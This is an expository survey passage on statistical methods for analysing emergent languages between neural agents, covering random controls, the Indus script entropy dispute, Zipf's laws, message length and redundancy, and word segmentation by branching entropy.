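Reassigning messages among inputs is one way to randomise a code. Other controls keep less of the original, so they are easier for a real code to beat. If a code differs from a control, the properties that the control keeps can't explain the result by themselves.

| Control | What it keeps | What it destroys | Hypothesis that a difference rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
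| Uniform random strings | Alphabet and, usually, message lengths | Symbol frequencies, order, link to inputs | All symbols are equally likely and independent |
| Strings matched for length and symbol frequency | Message lengths and symbol frequencies | Which symbols occur together, order, link to inputs | Symbols are independent, though some are more common |
| Symbols shuffled within messages | The symbols in each message and the input they go with | Order | Order is random |
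| Untrained senders | Network design, inputs and decoding method | Everything the agents learned | The network and inputs produce the pattern without training |
| Messages reassigned among inputs | Every message and its frequency | Link to inputs | Messages are unrelated to inputs |

Uniform random strings are a very weak control. If a sender ignores its input and sends A nine times out of ten, its messages will still differ greatly from them. Giving the random strings the same symbol frequencies as the messages removes that difference, so any remaining difference must come from how symbols combine.

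van der Wal, de Boer and colleagues (2020), in *The Grammar of Emergent Languages*, used both kinds of comparison. Their random baseline had the same vocabulary and message lengths as the agents' code, and their shuffled baseline also had the same symbol frequencies. They added a third set of messages generated from a simple grammar. This works as a check in the opposite direction, because a method that misses a grammar the experimenter put there can't show that the agents' code has none.

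Shuffling the symbols within each message destroys their order but keeps the symbols themselves. In the positional code for eight objects, 001, 010 and 100 stand for three different objects, but after shuffling a reader can only tell that the message contains a single 1. The number of 1s carries about 1.8 bits about the object, while the original message carries 3. A code that used separate symbols for colours and shapes, in either order, would lose no information.

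Untrained senders are a useful control because a network can give similar messages to similar inputs before it has learned anything. But an untrained sender may use its symbols with quite different frequencies from a trained one, so it isn't simply a stricter version of the shuffled codes. Untrained senders also can't account for changes that training causes regardless of the task, such as the fall in entropy that Boldt and Mortensen saw when every message earned a reward. For such changes, a better control is a sender trained with the same settings but with nothing to communicate.

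Reassigning messages among inputs breaks only the link between messages and inputs, so it can't change any of the statistics that the positional and parity codes share. The test needs a statistic that relates parts of messages to attributes, or the similarity of messages to the similarity of their inputs.

### The Indus script

The choice of control has been central to a long argument over whether the signs of the Indus civilisation are writing. The civilisation flourished in what is now Pakistan and north-western India from about 2600 to 1900 BCE and left about 4,000 inscriptions, mostly on seals. The inscriptions average about five signs each, from a stock of roughly 400. Nobody has produced an accepted decipherment, and National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026) describes a controversy over a new preprint that claims one. In 2004, Farmer, Sproat and Witzel argued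 that the signs were religious or political symbols rather than writing.

In *Entropic Evidence for Linguistic Structure in the Indus Script* (2009), Rao, Yadav and colleagues measured conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the next sign when the previous one is known. They compared a corpus of Indus texts, with 1,548 lines and 7,000 sign occurrences, to English, Sanskrit, Old Tamil and Sumerian, and to two artificial corpora meant to represent non-linguistic symbols. In one artificial corpus, any sign could follow any other with equal probability, and in the other, each sign had only one possible successor. The conditional entropy of the Indus signs was close to that of the languages and far from that of both artificial corpora. DNA and protein sequences had higher conditional entropy than the Indus signs, and a Fortran program had lower. Rao and colleagues concluded that these results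 made it more probable that the script represents language.

Sproat objected in *Ancient Symbols, Computational Linguistics, and the Reviewing Practices of the General Science Journals* (2010) that symbols can be random without being equally probable. Symbols stand for things, and some things come up more often than others, so a working symbol system is unlikely to use all its signs equally. A completely rigid system would convey no information. Nearly every system in use, whether writing or not, would therefore fall between the artificial extremes of equally probable random symbols and complete rigidity.

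Sproat generated a corpus with the sign frequencies of the Indus texts but no dependence between neighbouring signs, and it reproduced the "linguistic" curve. A set of 400 symbols whose frequencies fall with the 1.5 power of their rank also fit the curve very well. When neighbours are independent, conditional entropy equals the entropy of the symbol frequencies, which for this set is about 4.0 bits. The maximum for 400 symbols is 8.6 bits, so unequal frequencies alone can put a sequence with no order near the middle of the scale.

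Rao, Yadav and colleagues replied in *Entropy, the Indus Script, and Language* (2010) that they had never claimed that similar entropy proves a script is linguistic. They also pointed out that knowing the previous sign in the Indus texts reduces uncertainty about the next, an effect Sproat's artificial corpora can't reproduce. By the figures in their 2009 supplement, it reduces the uncertainty from that of a choice among 69 equally likely signs to that of a choice among 27. They also extended the comparison to blocks of up to six signs, using the NSB estimator, and the Indus texts still lay close to the languages.

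This is good evidence that the signs have order, but Sproat didn't claim otherwise, and wrote that researchers had known about the order for decades. More recently, *How Non-Linguistic Is the Indus Sign System?* (Nair, 2026) compared the sign sequences with 1,000 random shuffles and found them far more structured. The disagreement is over whether this kind of order is evidence of language.

Rao and colleagues compared their evidence to seeing stripes move in a jungle. The animal could be a zebra or a man in a costume, but the stripes still make a tiger more likely. In terms of probability, if L is the hypothesis that the signs are writing and E is the entropy result, then

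P(L|E)/P(not L|E) = P(L)/P(not L) × P(E|L)/P(E|not L)

The entropy result is strong evidence of writing only if few non-linguistic systems share it. Suppose nine out of ten writing systems have entropy in this range, and so do eight out of ten other symbol systems. Someone who began with even odds should then raise the probability of writing only to 53 percent. Judging the result therefore requires knowing how often real non-linguistic systems fall in this range, which artificial extremes can't show.

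In *A Statistical Comparison of Written Language and Nonlinguistic Symbol Systems* (2014), Sproat collected the missing data for seven non-linguistic systems, including totem poles, weather icons, and the symbols of gods on Mesopotamian boundary stones. The boundary stones had the highest conditional entropy of any system in his data, although Rao and colleagues had used them as their example of rigid order. Chinese had the lowest, and the other writing systems were mixed in with the non-linguistic ones. None of the conditional or block entropies differed significantly between the two groups. Seven systems are a small sample, but much better evidence about the last ratio than the artificial corpora were.

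Rao and colleagues complained that Sproat had ignored DNA and proteins, which are real non-linguistic sequences. Sproat replied that single DNA bases are the wrong units to measure, just as the zeros and ones in which a computer stores English text are the wrong units for measuring English. The same difficulty arises with an emergent language if nobody knows whether its units of meaning are single symbols or longer strings.

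Sampling error complicates all of these comparisons. The 417 signs can form about 174,000 pairs, but the 2009 corpus had only 7,000 signs in total. Both sides used smoothing, which estimates the probability of pairs that the sample doesn't contain. When Sproat applied smoothing to Arabic headlines, smaller samples gave higher entropies, the opposite of the plug-in bias. Studies that use different methods can therefore disagree even about the same texts.

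Sproat found a statistic that separated the groups fairly well. It is the share of symbol repetitions in a text that come directly after the symbol's previous occurrence. Most of the writing systems had low values. Classifiers trained on this and other measures labelled a sample of Indus seals as non-linguistic in 98 out of 100 runs. However, the statistic is partly a measure of text length, because a short text has little room for repetitions that aren't adjacent. When Sproat cut every text to six symbols, the separation got worse. Sproat considers shortness itself to be evidence that a system isn't writing, but that reasoning wouldn't carry over to emergent languages, where the experimenter sets the maximum message length.

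Rao, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *On statistical measures and ancient writing systems*, stood by their findings and argued that Sproat's entropy results favoured the view that the script may be writing. The results fit that view and the opposite one about equally well. *On the Non-Specificity of Statistical Measures Used in Script Decipherment* (2026) notes that people can still dispute the interpretation of a correct statistic.

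Entropy can help tell structure from chance. In *The Zipfian Challenge*, Bentz (2023) trained classifiers to tell writing from other sequences, including bird song, Morse code, uniform random strings and shuffled text, using the variety of characters, two kinds of entropy and the rate of adjacent repetition. With 100 characters, removing the entropy measures lowered one classifier's performance from 0.92 to 0.82. But shuffled text has the same character frequencies as the original and almost the same entropy rate by Bentz's estimate, so only the repetition rate helped identify it.

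A more demanding control uses sequences generated to fit a specific rival explanation. Nair generated one set that mimicked heraldic emblems and another that mimicked administrative codes, both with realistic frequencies and positional patterns. The Indus texts didn't cleanly match either set. This is evidence against those two models, but not against every possible non-linguistic system.

A similar dispute began in 2026 over much older marks. Saarland University (2026) announced that sign sequences on Stone Age objects had entropy comparable to that of proto-cuneiform, the forerunner of Mesopotamian writing. Critics replied in *Symbolic precursors to writing*, on the blog Language Log, that the analysis couldn't rule out that the marks were decoration.

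Researchers who train their own agents have an advantage over scholars of the Indus script, because they know what each message was about and can reassign messages among inputs or run an untrained sender. An overseer who has only a log of messages between agents can't do either. Short messages make the task harder still. Bentz's best classifier was right 98 percent of the time with 1,000 characters, but only 73 percent with ten.

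## What do symbol frequencies, symbol pairs and message lengths show?

The simplest way to analyze messages is to count how often each symbol and each pair of adjacent symbols occurs, and to measure how long the messages are. Researchers have mostly compared these statistics with those of random controls and human languages, whose word frequencies and word lengths follow two well-known regularities.

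### Zipf's two laws

Both regularities are named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf. According to the rank-frequency law, the probability of the i-th most common word is roughly

pᵢ ∝ 1/i^α

with α about 1. The most common word then occurs about twice as often as the second and ten times as often as the tenth. On a plot of log frequency against log rank, the words fall on a straight line.

According to the law of abbreviation, more frequent words tend to be shorter. *Zipf's Law of Abbreviation in a Logographic Script* (2026) notes that researchers have documented this in 986 languages, and argues that the interesting question is now how close vocabularies come to the shortest possible code.

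In *Optimal coding and the origins of Zipfian laws*, Ferrer-i-Cancho, Bentz and Seguin (2019) derive both laws from the goal of keeping messages short. If all words have to be different, the average length is lowest when the most common word gets the shortest string, the next most common gets the next shortest, and so on. An alphabet of N letters has N strings of length 1, N² of length 2 and N³ of length 3, so the length lᵢ of the i-th most common word grows roughly as log_N i. If word frequencies also have the highest entropy possible for a given average length, then pᵢ ∝ e^(−λlᵢ) for some constant λ. Substituting the length gives pᵢ ∝ i^(−λ/ln N), which is the rank-frequency law.

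There is a classic objection to reading these laws as signs of efficiency. A monkey that hits letter keys and the space bar at random also produces short words often and long words rarely. The psychologist George Miller concluded in 1957 that the rank-frequency law needs no appeal to least effort. Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues reply that random typing is itself an optimal code. If the monkey hits the space bar with probability q and words have at least one letter, a particular word of length l has probability

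((1 − q)/N)^l × q/(1 − q)

This falls with every added letter, so the most probable words already have the shortest strings, and no reassignment could lower the average length.

A code can therefore follow the laws even if its users don't try to be brief, as the monkey's does. We can learn more from a code in which frequent messages are longer than rare ones, because neither compression nor random typing would produce it. Neural agents developed such a code.

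### A game with a thousand inputs

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, trained a sender and a receiver on 1,000 distinct inputs with no internal structure. They sampled the inputs from a power law with α = 1, so the most common one appeared 13 percent of the time and the rarest a thousand times less often. The sender produced symbols one at a time until it chose an end symbol or reached the length limit, and the receiver then had to name the input. Alphabets had 3, 5, 10, 40 or 1,000 symbols, including the end symbol, and the main results use a limit of 30 symbols. The analysis covers only the runs that exceeded 99 percent accuracy on the full set of inputs, an average of 25 out of 48.

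The researchers compared message lengths with three references. One is the optimal code, which gives the shortest messages to the most common inputs. With 40 symbols, one message consists of the end symbol alone, 39 have one other symbol before it, and 1,521 have two. The optimal code for a thousand inputs therefore never needs more than three symbols per message, including the end symbol.

In random typing, a simulated monkey hits every key, including the end key, with equal probability, and starts again if its message is already taken. In Miller's version, the typing also determines how common each word is. Here the input frequencies are fixed in advance, so the proof that random typing is optimal doesn't apply. With a small alphabet, the common inputs get their messages first and use up the short ones, so the law of abbreviation appears. With 40 keys, nearly half of all messages reach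 the maximum length.

The third reference was the 1,000 most common words in English, Arabic, Russian and Spanish. The table shows average message lengths weighted by how often each input occurs, with the end symbol included.

| Alphabet size | Optimal code | Random typing | Emergent code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.55 | 7.56 | 26.98 |
| 10 | 2.82 | 11.27 | 26.73 |
| 40 | 2.29 | 21.30 | 29.40 |
| 1,000 | 1.86 | 29.67 | 29.98 |

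The corresponding figure is 3.68 for English and 3.14 for Arabic. When the agents had 40 symbols, close to the size of a human alphabet, their messages were about eight times as long as English words.

The weighted average also allows a test of the law of abbreviation. If one input comes up nine times in ten and another once, messages of lengths 1 and 3 average 1.2 symbols when the common input gets the shorter message and 2.8 when it gets the longer one. Chaabouni and colleagues shuffled each code's message lengths among the inputs 100,000 times. English, Arabic and the optimal code had significantly lower averages than their shuffled versions. The emergent codes with 5, 10 and 40 symbols had significantly higher ones, so more common inputs got longer messages. With 1,000 symbols, there was no significant relationship between frequency and length, because nearly all messages were close to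 the maximum length.

"Anti-efficient" can mean that common inputs get longer messages than rare ones, which reverses Zipf's law, or that messages are longer than necessary. The second effect is much larger, since almost every message is ten times longer than it needs to be. In *LazImpa*, Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020) repeated the game with 40 symbols and found that messages averaged 29.6 symbols when every input counted equally and 29.91 when common inputs counted more. The reversal of Zipf's law is statistically clear but amounts to about a third of a symbol.

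### Why the messages are long

To find out why trained senders' messages were so long, Chaabouni and colleagues examined untrained networks. Untrained senders chose all symbols, including the end symbol, with equal probability, so their messages were as long as the typing monkey's. Trained senders' messages were much longer with all but the largest alphabet, so training must have lengthened them.

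The researchers then gave messages to 50 untrained receivers. A receiver turns each message into a list of numbers, its internal state, and can distinguish two messages more easily if their states are far apart. The states were furthest apart for the emergent messages and much closer for human words. Chaabouni and colleagues concluded that receivers can distinguish long messages more easily even before training, while nothing penalises the sender for length. They cite an experiment in which people also preferred longer messages when these took no extra effort. But the emergent messages also differed from the others in their symbols, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of length.

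Making length costly did change the code. The experimenters added a penalty to the training error:

error + α × message length

The strength of the penalty is set by α. With 40 symbols and α = 0.5, the average message length fell from 29.40 to 7.22, and the code followed the law of abbreviation. Among the 40 most common inputs, less common inputs got longer messages, while the remaining inputs all got messages of similar length. Training was slower and succeeded less often. With 1,000 symbols and α = 1, message lengths came close to the optimum, but with stronger penalties the agents never learned to communicate.

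A length penalty doesn't always shorten messages, though. Rita and colleagues introduced theirs gradually, as the agents became accurate, and with an ordinary receiver the messages stayed long. The receiver relied on the last few symbols, so shortening the messages reduced accuracy, which switched off the penalty. They then trained an "impatient" receiver, which had to guess the input after every symbol. This moved the useful symbols to the front of the message. With both the penalty and the impatient receiver, the weighted average length fell to 3.78, compared with 3.55 for the four human languages. The impatient receiver alone was enough to produce the law of abbreviation, although messages were still around 20 symbols long.

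Part of the length may be a side effect of the training method. Ueda and Washio (2021), in *On the Relationship between Zipf's Law of Abbreviation and Interfering Noise*, point to a term that many experiments add to keep the sender exploring, which rewards uncertainty about the next symbol. This term makes a sender less likely to stop where it has learned to, so messages tend to grow. When they weakened the term at later positions, messages became shorter. More common inputs still had longer messages, so this side effect can't explain the reversal of Zipf's law. Ueda and Taniguchi (2023), in *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE For Natural Word Lengths and Segments*, suggest that the usual training objective is partly responsible because it implicitly treats all possible messages as equally probable.

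*Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), a review, calls the initial absence of the law of abbreviation perhaps the most illustrative mismatch between human and machine languages. A message's length may therefore reflect the network design and training settings more than the message's content.

### Symbols and pairs of symbols

Chaabouni and colleagues next examined the symbols in the long messages, using the codes with 40 symbols and a maximum length of 30. They collected one message for each of the 1,000 inputs, left out the end symbol and counted how often each remaining symbol appeared. A few symbols made up most of the text. Human languages also use some letters more than others, but much less unevenly. Since untrained senders used all symbols equally, this imbalance developed during training. It also can't simply reflect the input frequencies, because each input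 contributed one message to the count.

An uneven unigram distribution makes some bigrams common too. If 70 percent of symbols are A and the symbols are independent, 49 percent of pairs will be AA. To allow for this, the researchers generated 25 random control codes with the same average length and unigram distribution as the emergent code. The emergent code's bigram distribution was significantly more uneven than those of the controls, and more uneven than the distribution of letter pairs in human languages.

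The cause was repetition. For a symbol s, let P(s) be its share of all symbols and P(s, s) the share of all adjacent pairs in which it follows itself. If symbols were independent, P(s, s) would be about P(s)². For the ten most common symbols, Chaabouni and colleagues found that P(s, s) was higher than P(s)² in more than 97.5 percent of runs.

A code with four messages, AAAA, AABB, BBAA and BBBB, shows how the comparison works. It contains eight As and eight Bs, so P(A) = 0.5 and P(A)² = 0.25. Each message has three adjacent pairs, and five of the twelve pairs are AA, so P(A, A) = 5/12, or about 0.42, well above 0.25.

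| | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the code | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Average if symbols are shuffled within each message | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Average if all symbols are independent | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In the middle row, the symbols within each message are shuffled so that their order is random, yet AA still occurs four times on average instead of three. This is because AAAA and BBBB each contain only one kind of symbol, so shuffling doesn't change them. Half of the excess in this code therefore comes from which symbols occur together in a message, and the other half comes from their order.

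The same thing happens in general. Suppose each message m draws its symbols independently from its own mix, in which s has probability pₘ(s). If all messages are equally long, then

P(s, s) = average of pₘ(s)² ≥ (average of pₘ(s))² = P(s)²

The two sides are equal only if s is equally common in every message. Any code that uses different symbols for different inputs can therefore pass the test, even if the order of its symbols doesn't matter. The matched control codes have the same limitation, since they match the symbol frequencies of the whole code, not of each message.

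The messages show that symbol order matters. In one code with five symbols, the messages for the four most common inputs all contain a run of seven to ten 1s, followed by a stretch of mostly 4s. Symbols in random order would very rarely produce this pattern. A control that shuffled the symbols within each message would show how much of the bigram result comes from such runs.

Comparing P(s, s) with P(s)² showed that repetition was the cause of the uneven bigrams. Bigram counts alone wouldn't have shown this, because a code that strictly alternated between A and B would also have very uneven bigrams, since AA and BB would never occur.

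### Does the repetition mean anything?

A run of 1s could carry information, for example if its length identified the input, or it could be filler that the sender produces before the part that matters. Symbol counts can't distinguish these possibilities, because they don't involve the inputs or the receiver. Repetition increased when Chaabouni and colleagues raised the length limit, although the number of inputs stayed the same, which hints that some of it is filler.

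Rita and colleagues replaced one symbol of a message at random and checked whether the receiver still named the right input. In messages of about 30 symbols, only 3.33 on average (11 percent) made a difference, and nearly all of these were at the end. Three symbols are plenty for this task, since two symbols other than the end symbol already allow 1,521 combinations. When the researchers removed all the symbols that made no difference, the lengths of the remaining messages followed the law of abbreviation and came close to the optimal code, so the inefficiency apparently came from the long, mostly useless beginnings of the messages.

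This is good evidence that much of the repetition carries no meaning, but replacing one symbol at a time can miss repetition that serves as a backup. If a sender repeats every symbol three times and the receiver uses the majority symbol, replacing any one symbol would never change the answer. The test would then find no informative symbols, even though the receiver relies fully on the message. Replacing a whole run of repeated symbols at once would distinguish backup copies from filler.

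Researchers have interpreted repetition as useful in at least one case. *Towards Learning to Speak and Hear Through Multi-Agent Communication* (2021) describes senders that communicate through sound. Two of them, trained independently and with different kinds of receivers, repeated the same pair of speech sounds for the same content. Senders with a discrete channel repeated themselves less. The paper suggests that repetition helps the listener, which is plausible when the channel carries sound.

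*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018) reports unigram and bigram counts for agents that bargained over items. When each agent was rewarded only for its own share, most messages repeated one fixed symbol whatever the items were, so they conveyed nothing. When the agents shared the reward, one of them used a variety of symbols, with a long tail of rare bigrams that resembled a Zipf distribution. The messages of the agent that opened the negotiation still carried no information.

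In most of the writing systems that Sproat studied, few repetitions were adjacent. By that measure, the codes in this game would probably look non-linguistic, even though the agents use them to identify 99 percent of inputs correctly.

### What noise changes

People speak with limited memory and in noisy surroundings, which could explain why human languages are brief in some ways and redundant in others. Ueda and Washio added noise during training to a game with 256 inputs and 40 symbols. They disturbed the sender's internal state, disturbed the receiver's, or replaced some symbols in transit, testing each kind of noise separately. They then calculated the rank correlation between an input's frequency and the length of its message. A positive value means that common inputs have longer messages.

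| Noise | Correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.327 |
| Sender, from weakest to strongest | 0.113, 0.109, 0.008 |
| Receiver, from weakest to strongest | 0.273, 0.280, 0.268 |
| Channel, 1, 5 and 10 percent of symbols replaced | 0.261, 0.236, 0.249 |

Only noise in the sender made a large difference. Ueda and Washio suggest that this noise builds up with each symbol, which makes long messages hard to produce consistently. Noise in the receiver mattered less because the receiver already relied on the later symbols, so forgetting the earlier ones did little harm.

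The strongest sender noise removed the reversal of Zipf's law but didn't produce the law itself, since a correlation of 0.008 is indistinguishable from zero. Only 6 of the 32 runs in that setting succeeded. The experimenters had also penalized messages longer than 30 symbols, which they acknowledge resembles the explicit length pressure they wanted to avoid.

Repeating or overlapping information would protect a message against symbols lost to channel noise. Ueda and Washio found that the more symbols the channel replaced during training, the less often a single replacement misled the receiver after training. They interpreted this as redundancy, whereas Rita and colleagues had interpreted a similar result, symbols that could be replaced without harm, as a lack of information. Results from replacing one symbol at a time fit both interpretations.

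Klamra, Keur and Alhama (2025), in *Noise May Drown Out Words but Foster Compositionality*, measured redundancy from the messages themselves:

R = 1 − H(M)/H_max(M)

H(M) is the entropy of the messages, and H_max(M) is the highest entropy that messages with the same distribution of lengths could have. The positional code for eight objects has 3 bits of entropy and uses all eight strings of three binary symbols, so R = 0. If the sender repeated each symbol three times, the entropy would still be 3 bits, but strings of nine binary symbols can have up to 9 bits, so R would be 2/3.

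In the game Klamra and colleagues used, the receiver picked the target out of five candidates. The maximum message length ranged from two to five symbols, and the alphabet had ten. The channel either replaced symbols with a blank (erasure) or deleted them without a trace, and the probability of losing a symbol ranged from 0 to 30 percent. As noise increased, the redundancy of the messages senders produced fell or stayed the same in most settings, although the researchers had expected it to rise. A small length penalty in the training objective didn't explain this, because redundancy was similar without it.

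Topographic similarity, a common measure of compositionality, rose with moderate erasure when inputs were lists of attributes and with deletion when they were images. Compositional messages can survive damage, since a listener who hears only "red" or only "hat" still learns something about a red hat. Klamra and colleagues argue that compositionality, or some other feature, may make codes robust without redundancy. In *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, Vital, Sardinha and Melo argue that agents trained with noise coped better with masked symbols because their messages were more redundant. Klamra and colleagues question this explanation. In their own experiments, agents trained with noise often coped better too, even as measured redundancy fell.

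However, this result depends on how one defines redundancy. Senders in this study chose messages partly at random even after training, so H(M) includes variation unrelated to the target. With deletion noise and lists of attributes, the entropy of the sent messages rose with noise while their mutual information with the target fell, so the senders must have used a greater variety of messages for the same target. That lowers R, but having several ways to express one thing is also a kind of redundancy, as Klamra and colleagues mention for human language. Their finding is strong evidence that noise doesn't automatically lead to repetition or padding, but weaker evidence that the codes contain no backup information.

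### The missing long tail

The rank-frequency law takes more care to apply to emergent codes than the law of abbreviation, because it concerns words, and it's often unclear what counts as a word. If we treat a whole message as a word, the result can be trivial. In the game of Chaabouni and colleagues, each input corresponds to a word, and the experimenters drew the inputs from a power law. Any code that gives each input its own message will therefore have Zipfian message frequencies, even if the messages are random strings. If the inputs were equally likely, the messages would be equally frequent.

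Symbol frequencies can have a long tail of rare symbols only if the alphabet is large enough. In *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, Boldt and Mortensen note that only one of eight emergent-language systems in an existing collection used more than 70 different symbols. They searched for training settings that would make codes more useful for teaching a network human languages. The best codes had alphabets of around 10,000 symbols, and the agents used about 1,000 of them after training.

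Even these codes didn't follow the rank-frequency law. On a plot of log frequency against log rank, human languages formed a roughly straight line, with many rare words at the end. In the emergent codes, the more common symbols had fairly similar frequencies, then frequency dropped to almost zero in what Boldt and Mortensen call a "cliff". They consider this somewhat expected because the inputs in their game were uniformly distributed, so the agents didn't have to talk about some things more often than others. Training the same agents on inputs drawn from a power law would test that explanation.

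A more human-like distribution can also have sources other than uneven inputs. Rita and colleagues combined a penalty on length with an impatient receiver and obtained unigram frequencies close to those of letters in human languages, without the runs of repeated symbols. The agents were still communicating about the same thousand inputs. The researchers hadn't aimed for this distribution, and it was inefficient, since using all symbols equally would have allowed shorter messages.

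## Can a code be divided into words and described by a grammar?

To test the rank-frequency law on an emergent code, we have to know what its words are. Written English has spaces between words, but speech and the messages of neural agents don't. Linguists have a method for finding word boundaries from the sounds alone, and researchers have tried it on emergent codes. Others have skipped words and looked for a grammar of single symbols.

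### Harris's articulation scheme

The linguist Zellig Harris proposed the method in the mid-1950s, and *An Efficient, Probabilistically Sound Algorithm for Segmentation and Word Discovery* describes his original procedure. For each possible beginning of a sentence, Harris counted how many different sounds could come next in some grammatical sentence. He placed a boundary wherever this count was at least as high as it was one sound earlier and one sound later. Within a word only a few sounds can follow, but the next word can start with almost any sound.

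The slides *On the Word Boundaries of Emergent Languages* (Ueda, 2023) illustrate this with the word "natural". After "n", the next letter could be almost anything. After "nat", it may be "u" or "i", and after "natura", it must be "l". After the whole word, the next letter is hard to predict again.

Later researchers replaced Harris's count with branching entropy:

h(s) = −Σₐ P(a|s) log₂ P(a|s)

Here s is a string of symbols, and P(a|s) is how often the symbol a comes next when s occurs. The average of h(s) over all strings of a given length is the conditional entropy of the next symbol. In human languages this average falls as strings get longer, because more context makes the next symbol easier to predict. Within a particular text, though, the branching entropy h(s) repeatedly falls and rises. According to Harris's articulation scheme, word boundaries tend to occur where it rises.

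A simple algorithm uses this to cut up a message:

1. Start at the first symbol and calculate its branching entropy.
2. Add the next symbol to the string and recalculate. If branching entropy has gone up by more than a chosen threshold, mark a boundary after the string.
3. Keep adding symbols until the string nearly reaches the end of the message, then start again from the second symbol, the third, and so on.

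Suppose a code has four messages, which occur equally often: dattam for a red circle, datkod for a red square, miktam for a blue circle and mikkod for a blue square. For dattam, the first pass gives these values:

| String | Possible next symbols | Branching entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| d | a | 0 |
| da | t | 0 |
| dat | t, k | 1 |
| datt | a | 0 |
| datta | m | 0 |

With a threshold of 0, the rise after "dat" marks a boundary. Starting from later symbols adds no other boundaries. For example, "a" and "at" both have a branching entropy of 1 bit, so the entropy doesn't rise from one to the next. The other three messages also split in the middle, which gives the words dat, mik, tam and kod. Single symbols don't have a fixed meaning in this code, since d occurs in the word for red and in the word for square.

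The algorithm can also miss words. In the positional code for eight objects, every symbol is a word of its own, but all eight strings of 0s and 1s are equally common. The next symbol is therefore always equally likely to be 0 or 1, so branching entropy never rises and the algorithm finds no boundaries.

### Why the segments may mean nothing

The algorithm never uses the objects, so it would find the same four words if someone reassigned the messages to different objects. There are 24 ways to assign four messages to four objects. In eight of them, each word stands for a colour or a shape. In the other 16, one of the two words in every message stands for neither. For example, tam could occur in the messages for the red circle and the blue square.

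Segmentation by branching entropy finds segments even in random strings. In a finite sample, some symbols follow a string more often than others by chance, so branching entropy goes up and down, and with a threshold of 0 every rise becomes a boundary. As Ueda and Taniguchi point out, no one would believe that segments from a code with randomly drawn symbols are meaningful words. Researchers can check the boundaries in a human language against a dictionary, but they have no correct answer for an emergent code.

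Ueda, Ishii and Miyao (2023), in *On the Word Boundaries of Emergent Languages Based on Harris's Articulation Scheme*, therefore used three indirect criteria:

- Messages should have more boundaries when objects have more attributes.
- A code should have more distinct segments when each attribute has more values.
- Topographic similarity, the rank correlation between distances among inputs and distances among messages, should be higher when segments are the units than when single symbols are.

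The third criterion comes from an observation by the linguist André Martinet. The word "apple" refers to a fruit but its individual letters don't, so similarity of meaning should show up in shared words more than in shared letters.

A perfect code can fail this criterion. In the invented code above, changing one word always changes exactly three symbols, so topographic similarity is 1 at both levels. This is only because the vocabulary is so small. With more words, some would look alike by accident, which would lower topographic similarity over symbols. In *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication*, Gilberti, Storks and Dai (2026) built larger codes that gave each value its own string and joined the strings end to end. Topographic similarity over symbols was only about 0.63 for these codes, so correct segments would have scored clearly higher.

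### An experiment with 4,096 objects

Ueda, Ishii and Miyao trained agents on a game in which the receiver had to reconstruct an object from the message. Messages could have up to 32 symbols from an alphabet of eight. There were always 4,096 objects, but the number of attributes and values varied. The table lists five of the settings. The last two columns give the results expected from an ideal code, which has a separate word for every value and uses one word per attribute in each message.

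| Attributes | Values per attribute | Boundaries per message | Distinct segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 1 | 128 |
| 3 | 16 | 2 | 48 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 32 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 24 |
| 12 | 2 | 11 | 24 |

Ueda, Ishii and Miyao first found that, as in human languages, conditional entropy fell steadily as strings got longer and branching entropy moved up and down. But the codes met none of the three criteria. They concluded that emergent languages lack meaningful word boundaries in Harris's sense, and that the standard signaling game lacks something that human language has.

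The two preconditions are easy to meet. Longer context can't make the next symbol harder to predict on average, and in a finite sample the plug-in estimate falls further because long strings are rare. With eight symbols there are 262,144 possible strings of length six, about twice the number of symbols in 4,096 full-length messages. A code of random strings would therefore probably meet both preconditions too.

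The failure on the criteria is more informative, but it has several possible explanations. Four symbols would be enough to give every object its own message, so 32-symbol messages leave a lot of room for filler. If the agents filled their messages the way Rita and colleagues' agents did, many boundaries would fall in parts the receiver doesn't use.

### What a learned prior changes

Ueda and Taniguchi blamed the training objective. The usual one rewards the sender S and the receiver R for making the correct object x probable given the message m:

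average of log R(x|m)

Adding the logarithm of a uniform prior over messages, log(1/number of possible messages), to the training objective doesn't affect training, because it is a constant. The agents therefore train as if the receiver had a prior that made every possible message equally likely. Far more messages are long than short, so this prior favors long messages. With eight symbols and an end symbol, about seven-eighths of all possible messages have the maximum length.

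Ueda and Taniguchi replaced this prior with one that the receiver learns. The receiver gets a small language model that predicts each symbol from the ones before it:

P(m) = P(m₁) × P(m₂|m₁) × P(m₃|m₁m₂) × …

The new objective is the average over objects of

E[log R(x|m)] − β D(S(M|x) ‖ P(M))

where E is the average over the messages the sender might produce for x, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the sender's choice of messages is from what the receiver expects. The weight β starts near zero and rises toward 1 during training. Writing out the divergence gives

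E[log R(x|m)] + β E[log P(m)] + β H(S(M|x))

The first term rewards accuracy. The second penalises surprisal, −log P(m), which is high when a message is hard for the receiver to predict. The third rewards variety in the sender's messages, much like the exploration term in earlier experiments. This is the objective used to train variational autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and reconstruct data.

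The researchers trained agents with five combinations of attributes and values, 16 times per objective. They compared the new objective with the usual one plus an exploration term, and with a version of the new objective that used a fixed prior favouring short messages.

| Criterion | Usual objective | Fixed prior | Learned prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attributes, more boundaries | No | No | Yes |
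| More values, more segments | No | No | Yes |
| Higher topographic similarity over segments than symbols | No | No | No |

The fixed-prior control shows that the form of the objective wasn't enough, and that the prior also had to adapt to the messages. The result also depends somewhat on the segmentation algorithm's threshold. When the threshold was 0.5 instead of 0, the number of segments no longer rose consistently with the number of values.

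On the third criterion, topographic similarity increased at both levels with the learned prior, but it increased more for symbols. Ueda and Taniguchi suspect that segments have spelling variants. If dat were sometimes spelled dad, comparing segments would count the two as unrelated words, while comparing symbols would show that they share two letters.

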